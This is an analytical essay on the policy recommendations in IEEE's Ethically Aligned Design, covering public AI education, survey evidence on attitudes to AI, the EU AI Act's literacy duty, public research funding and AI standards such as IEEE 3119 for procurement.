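Expertise in government can also help the public if the government publishes what it finds. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the British institute, wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and his office published it the next day. American reporters, by contrast, have had to rely on anonymous former officials to learn what is happening at CAISSI.

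Publication of test results is not among the proposals in issue 5, although the committee does want the public to learn about the testing and regulation that protect them. Its main proposals are:

- an international forum of companies, governments and civil society groups, which would agree on best practice and turn it into norms and standards;
- more money for interdisciplinary research and communication, on subjects from the nature of intelligence to liability and privacy;
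- access to technical experts for independent journalists;
- public outreach on the risks and rewards of A/IS;
- courses for lawyers, legislators and people who work with A/IS.

The proposed forum fits poorly in a list about public education, because its members would set standards and most people would never hear of it. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has a similar membership, but nothing indicates that the idea came from IEEE.

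The research proposal is more useful because it also covers communication. A study of bias in benefits software could help claimants if somebody explained it to them in plain language. The committee doesn't say who should do this or how to tell whether it worked.

The courses would probably have the most direct effect, since a few hundred legislators make decisions for everyone. The committee wants students to learn that A/IS need measurable standards of performance and ethics, and that methods for measuring them are still immature. This lesson is more useful than general enthusiasm or alarm, because a legislator who understood it would ask a supplier how it had measured its error rate. Version 2 seems to have served as course material, since IEEE received comments on it from 16 groups at the University of Virginia, most of them students or members of its engineering school.

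Version 2 proposed funding independent journalism, while the First Edition offers reporters only access to expertise. Governments that pay journalists may expect favourable coverage, which is a reason to drop the funding. But expert advice can also be slanted if the government or a company chooses the expert, and a newspaper without a technology reporter has nobody to take the advice.

### Informing people or winning them over

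Version 2 also warned that fear of A/IS could lead the public to resist them, which treated opposition as a problem to solve through education. The First Edition dropped the warning and said that communication should cover "both the positive and negative potential" of the technology.

Public comments may have played a part. Karen Rivoire, a human resources specialist, told IEEE that sustainability campaigns had shown that "fear mongering does not work", and asked it to stop using images of robots taking over. She also thought a single page of simple questions would change behaviour more than a full report. However, she objected to frightening people, while version 2 addressed fear that people already had.

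The older aim of winning public acceptance is still present in places. In issue 2 the committee wants expertise to help in "gaining public trust", and the only survey finding it reports in the reading list for issue 5 is that people with more experience of robots view them more favourably. It never says whether outreach would have succeeded if people learned more and then opposed a system. Suppose the woman in the benefits case learns how often the software is wrong and campaigns against it. The outreach has worked if its aim is to inform people, but failed if its aim is to win their acceptance.

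### Does knowledge make people more favourable?

The survey, published in June 2015, is a Eurobarometer, one of the European Commission's regular opinion polls, and covered attitudes to robots, driverless vehicles and autonomous drones. The link between experience and approval is a correlation, and experience may not cause the approval. People who already like machines are more likely to buy a robot or take a job that involves one. Income, education or age could also affect both how often people meet robots and what they think of them. Experience also isn't the same as knowledge, since someone can own a robot vacuum cleaner for years without learning anything about automated decisions. The share of Europeans with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in the poll the committee cites.

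The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a stronger comparison. Among AI experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, compared with 11% of the public. This gap does not clearly support the committee's premise, because people who are excited about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and many experts earn their living from it. Similar shares of the two groups, 56% of experts and 58% of the public, worried that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI. So the experts' greater knowledge did not make them want less regulation.

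Wider use has not reassured the public either. In another Pew survey, from June 2025, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025), a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that in the 17 countries with earlier data, people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it as they used it more. News coverage and the technology also changed, so these trends don't prove that use causes worry, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity alone wins people over.

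Tully, Longoni and Appel tested knowledge more directly in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). They reported that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed magical to them. Teaching people how AI works might therefore make them less keen on it. That would be a problem for companies selling AI, but it is not an argument against education meant to help people judge for themselves.

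### The EU's duty to train staff

The EU has made part of this recommendation law, but only for workplaces, not for the public. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff enough "AI literacy" for their work. This duty would cover the caseworker who relies on the disability score, but not the woman whose payments stop. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching this duty.

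In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and the member states encourage organisations to train people. The benefits agency would still need competent, trained staff to oversee its software, because a separate article requires this for high-risk systems. But an employer whose staff used an ordinary chatbot to draft letters would no longer have to teach them about it.

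## Public funding for ethical AI research, standards and government purchasing

Even well-trained caseworkers depend on the software their agency buys and on what researchers know about the risks. Issue 3 of IEEE's First Edition covers both. Its heading describes governance and ethics as "core components" of A/IS research, development, acquisition and use, but nearly all of the text is about research and standards.

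### The economic argument

The committee expects national investment in ethical A/IS research to bring growth, jobs and better public services. It cites a 2016 White House report that recommended public spending on AI research in general. The report is reasonable support for public research, but it is little evidence of the value of ethical research in particular. The committee's examples have the same weakness. Self-driving cars that prevent deaths are a benefit of the technology, and a country could have them without funding any work on ethics.

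The argument's missing step is probably that badly designed systems are expensive. Australia's automated Robodebt scheme used averaged income figures to accuse welfare recipients of owing money, and the government later had to refund or cancel more than A$1 billion in debts. But a lawyer could have stopped Robodebt, because the calculation was unlawful, so the case supports checking systems before use more than it supports researching them.

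The committee asks governments to:

- fund research that compares ways of governing A/IS, nationally and globally, and assesses whether they meet society's needs;
- bring a diverse set of people into standards-making, and build independent vetting, certification and audit into the standards;
- set up research groups that reward work which benefits the public but "may not be commercially viable".

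Research comparing forms of governance would have been most useful before the EU and others passed their AI laws, but it is easier now because researchers can compare countries with and without binding rules.

### Research that companies will not pay for

The request for non-commercial research rests on an argument about market failure that the committee doesn't spell out. Suppose a reliable method for finding bias in benefits software would cost £2 million to develop and would save each of 400 agencies £20,000. The agencies would save £8 million in total, but no single agency would spend £2 million to save £20,000. A company could develop the method and sell it, but it may never recover its money if competitors can copy the method cheaply. The claimants who would gain most aren't customers, so their benefit wouldn't add to the company's revenue. A government can pay for the development and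 give the method to everyone.

Emil Vlad, the engineer who doubted that explainability was always worthwhile, described another kind of market failure in his comments on version 2, which IEEE published. He blamed short-sighted managers for neglecting good engineering practice to meet schedules and budgets, under pressure from customers and competitors. He wanted legal and economic measures that would make companies bear the cost of risks to health, safety and the environment. Such measures would give a supplier a reason to study its own product without public money, but not to share what it learned, so the 400 agencies would still lack a common method. Governments could sensibly combine these measures with public funding.

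Governments also risk paying for research that companies would have done anyway. A company that sells a chatbot has a commercial reason to stop it from giving dangerous advice, but much less reason to find out whether disabled claimants understand their appeal rights. The committee's criterion of commercial viability is the right way to tell these cases apart, but the committee does not say who should apply it.

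Governments fund some research of this kind. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, initially a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping AI systems under human control and acting as intended. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. By comparison, Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024.

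These totals measure different things, so they cannot be used to calculate what share of AI spending goes to ethics. The British and Canadian programmes pay for particular kinds of research and testing, in some cases over several years. The Stanford figure is money that investors put into companies, which spend it on chips, salaries, marketing and some safety research of their own. Both public programmes concentrate on advanced AI, so a researcher studying bias in benefits software would probably need funding from elsewhere.

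### From leadership to ethics

The committee had not settled on the purpose of public research when it published version 2. In the introduction to the Policy chapter, it described ethics as a core competency. In IEEE's *Executive Summary* of the same draft, the aim was to "attain research and development leadership", and the heading of the relevant section included the phrase "continued leadership in A/IS". That phrase suited the United States, where the text came from, but not most of the governments the committee was advising, because a country can only continue to lead if it is already ahead.

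The First Edition's heading no longer mentions leadership. The change is substantive because leadership and ethics can require opposite decisions. Suppose two countries could each spend six months testing a new system before using it. If both test, neither gains a lead, but if only one does, the other moves ahead. A government that cares only about leading will skip the tests whatever its rival does, either to get ahead or to avoid falling behind, while one that cares about whether the system is safe and fair has a reason to test in either case.

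The two aims also conflict over secrecy. A government that funds a good method for detecting bias should publish it if the aim is to protect people, but may prefer to keep it secret if the aim is to stay ahead of competitors.

The two aims do not always conflict. A country with no AI industry may lack the experts to judge imported systems, and a country whose companies lead the market has more influence over how everyone else's systems work. The committee could have argued that governments need some progress on the first aim to achieve the second. It removed the word "leadership" but kept the call for every nation to spend more, without saying what a government should do when it must choose between funding speed and funding ethics.

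### What IEEE-USA asked for in 2018

IEEE-USA kept the emphasis on leadership that the committee had moved away from. In its *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), the letter that repeated the committee's six principles on human rights, IEEE-USA recommended that the US government double the budget of its research programme on robotics and intelligent systems in 2020, with a target of $1 billion in five years. It also wanted significant annual increases for the computing division of the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, and noted that the division had supported early work behind Google's search algorithm.

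Google's search engine became extremely profitable, but the early research was too uncertain for most companies to fund. The committee's case for public money is different, because the research it asked for may never make a profit.

IEEE-USA's letter listed seven research priorities, including formal techniques for building ethical principles into autonomous systems, faster hardware, medical AI and defence against cyberattacks. It also asked the government to remove legal obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social impacts of AI. That list closely resembles the subjects the committee wants standards to cover. IEEE-USA could have taken it from version 2, which the letter cited, but both documents may have taken it from IEEE-USA's earlier statement.

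The letter differs most from the First Edition on international cooperation. The committee hoped that governments, companies and NGOs would share data and develop common norms. IEEE-USA wanted closer scientific ties with allies such as Canada, Japan and Germany. But it also wanted the government's AI advisers to take part in decisions on export controls and foreign investment, to protect American technology from "economic rivals".

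### Who writes the standards and who checks them

The committee says standards would make public and private investment in A/IS more efficient. It wants international standards to include measures of a system's benefits to society and of the risks it increases or decreases. Investors could then compare products on more than price. But there is no agreed way to measure these benefits. Karen Rivoire, a human resources specialist, noticed a similar problem in version 2 and asked what baseline measure of progress IEEE already had.

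Standards matter more now than they did in 2019 because legislators rely on them. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are "deliberately open-ended" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and European standards bodies write most of the technical detail. For instance, the Act requires the benefits agency's software to be accurate, but a standard may determine how the supplier measures accuracy and whether it can report an average that hides errors about people with a mental illness.

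This gives a lot of influence to whoever attends the meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half of the 143 members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Critics see this as industry writing its own rules. Defenders usually reply that companies have the technical knowledge and that standards bodies let others take part. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) stresses that it is independent of states and open to participants from anywhere.

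Open meetings help, but they don't make participation in standards work equal. A standard can take three to five years to develop, and a large company can pay an engineer to attend throughout, while a disability charity probably cannot. The committee asked governments to "encourage" diverse participation, but paying such a charity's expenses would do more.

Unlike Ross Nippoldt, the software tester, Rivoire did not want third-party checks. She wrote that governance was "not about watchdogs and bodies" but about empowering every individual, and she did not want more surveillance. The committee sided with Nippoldt in IEEE's final text. Rivoire's approach might improve the work of a conscientious engineer, but it would not help a claimant if the agency handling the claim did not want to find its own mistakes.

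The committee does not say who the checkers should be independent of. An auditor the supplier chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. IEEE has a milder version of this problem, since it writes AI ethics standards, sells some of them, and runs its own certification programme.

### A standard for buying AI

The heading of issue 3 includes "acquisition", but the committee makes no recommendation about it, which is a serious omission. Before it signs a contract, an agency can refuse to pay unless the supplier discloses its error rates. It needs no new law to do this, but it has much less power to demand disclosure after signing.

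IEEE later filled the gap with standard 3119, on the procurement of AI and automated decision systems. It approved the project in September 2021 and released the 177-page standard on 23 May 2025 (IEEE, 2025). In the project's published scope, IEEE SA names Ethically Aligned Design as the foundation for the project's approach to procurement. However, the scope cites the report as a whole, not the Policy chapter. In IEEE SA's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*, Gisele Waters, who chaired the working group, singled out the report's General Principles, which are in a different chapter.

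IEEE SA's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists the standard's six processes as problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation, contract negotiation and contract monitoring. The example of the disability agency shows what each might involve.

The agency would start by defining its problem. If claims are slow because doctors send their reports late, software that scores claims will not help. Waters told NASPO (2025), an association of American state purchasing officials, that AI "may or may not be a solution" to the need an organisation identifies. The agency would then prepare its solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. This is the time to ask for error rates for each type of disability, because bidders who have not promised the figures may later refuse to provide them. An earlier draft had only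 five processes, and IEEE SA considers the addition of solicitation preparation significant.

Next, the agency would evaluate the vendor and the product separately, since a reputable company can sell a bad product and the maker of a good one may have nobody available to investigate complaints. The agency could test the product on old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. It would then negotiate a contract that lets it inspect records, bring in an outside auditor and switch the software off. The contract could also permit reverse engineering, which the committee stopped recommending after version 2.

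Monitoring continues after the purchase because a system can start doing things the buyer did not intend. Cari Miller, who worked on the standard with Waters, described to NASPO an American local government that put AI sensors on rubbish trucks to find potholes. The sensors also began reporting the locations of homeless people's camps. An agency that checked only whether the system found potholes would have missed this.

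In the same interview, Waters warned about free trials. A supplier offers its software at no cost, staff come to depend on it, and the agency then finds it hard to leave, often without there having been any competition or public debate. An agency could avoid every safeguard in the standard this way without breaking a rule. Tech Policy Press' *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose* makes the related argument that accountable purchasing requires the state to define the problem through consultation and study whether a solution is feasible before it designs the vendor's work.

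It is less clear how much say the public would have. Waters promised "robust public engagement" in 2021, and her list of interested parties included community advocates. In its article on the finished standard, IEEE SA names partners, vendors and suppliers as the three key groups, all of which help to provide the system. It also says that vendors "lead" the middle and later phases, which is when the agency should be questioning them. The article does not mention claimants, although it promotes a training course and may simplify the standard.

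### Standards for designers and boards

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, gives developers a process for handling ethical concerns during design. They identify the values of the people a system will affect and turn these into requirements that engineers can test. For the benefits software, respect for claimants might become a requirement that no payment stops until the claimant has received notice and had time to reply. In December 2017, IEEE listed the project as one of 11 that Ethically Aligned Design had inspired, so the standard was developed alongside the Policy chapter.

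IEEE 2863 is for the people who run organisations that develop or use AI. IEEE (2026) lists it as active, and its board approved it on 4 June 2026, more than six years after authorising the project. It is a "recommended practice", so it gives governing bodies recommendations rather than requirements. Unlike the Policy chapter, it includes case studies on how to resolve tensions between principles.

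### Do governments use them?

There is little evidence that governments use these standards. IEEE SA names no public body that has bought a system under 3119. The standard's developers had trouble even finding agencies to test the draft, according to Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Aims to Strengthen AI Procurement with Sandbox Testing Approach*, an automated summary that is weak evidence on its own. They approached 12. An EU agency and a group of British local authorities seemed promising, but both faced lengthy approvals.

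IEEE SA's *About the Program* lists many public bodies in its programme for governments, including Germany's network regulator, three South Korean organisations and Rwanda's utilities regulator. They take part in discussions about standards in general, so their participation does not show that any of them uses IEEE 3119, 7000 or 2863.

One reseller charges about €167 for a digital copy of 3119, which is trivial for a ministry but may deter a town council that isn't sure it needs the document. Governments can also write their own rules. On 31 July 2025, about two months after IEEE released 3119, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency adopted a technical standard for agencies that develop or buy AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Transformation Agency adopted technical standard for government's use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects the standard to Australia's own ethics principles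 and assurance framework. A national standard can fit the country's purchasing law, and the government can order its departments to follow it.
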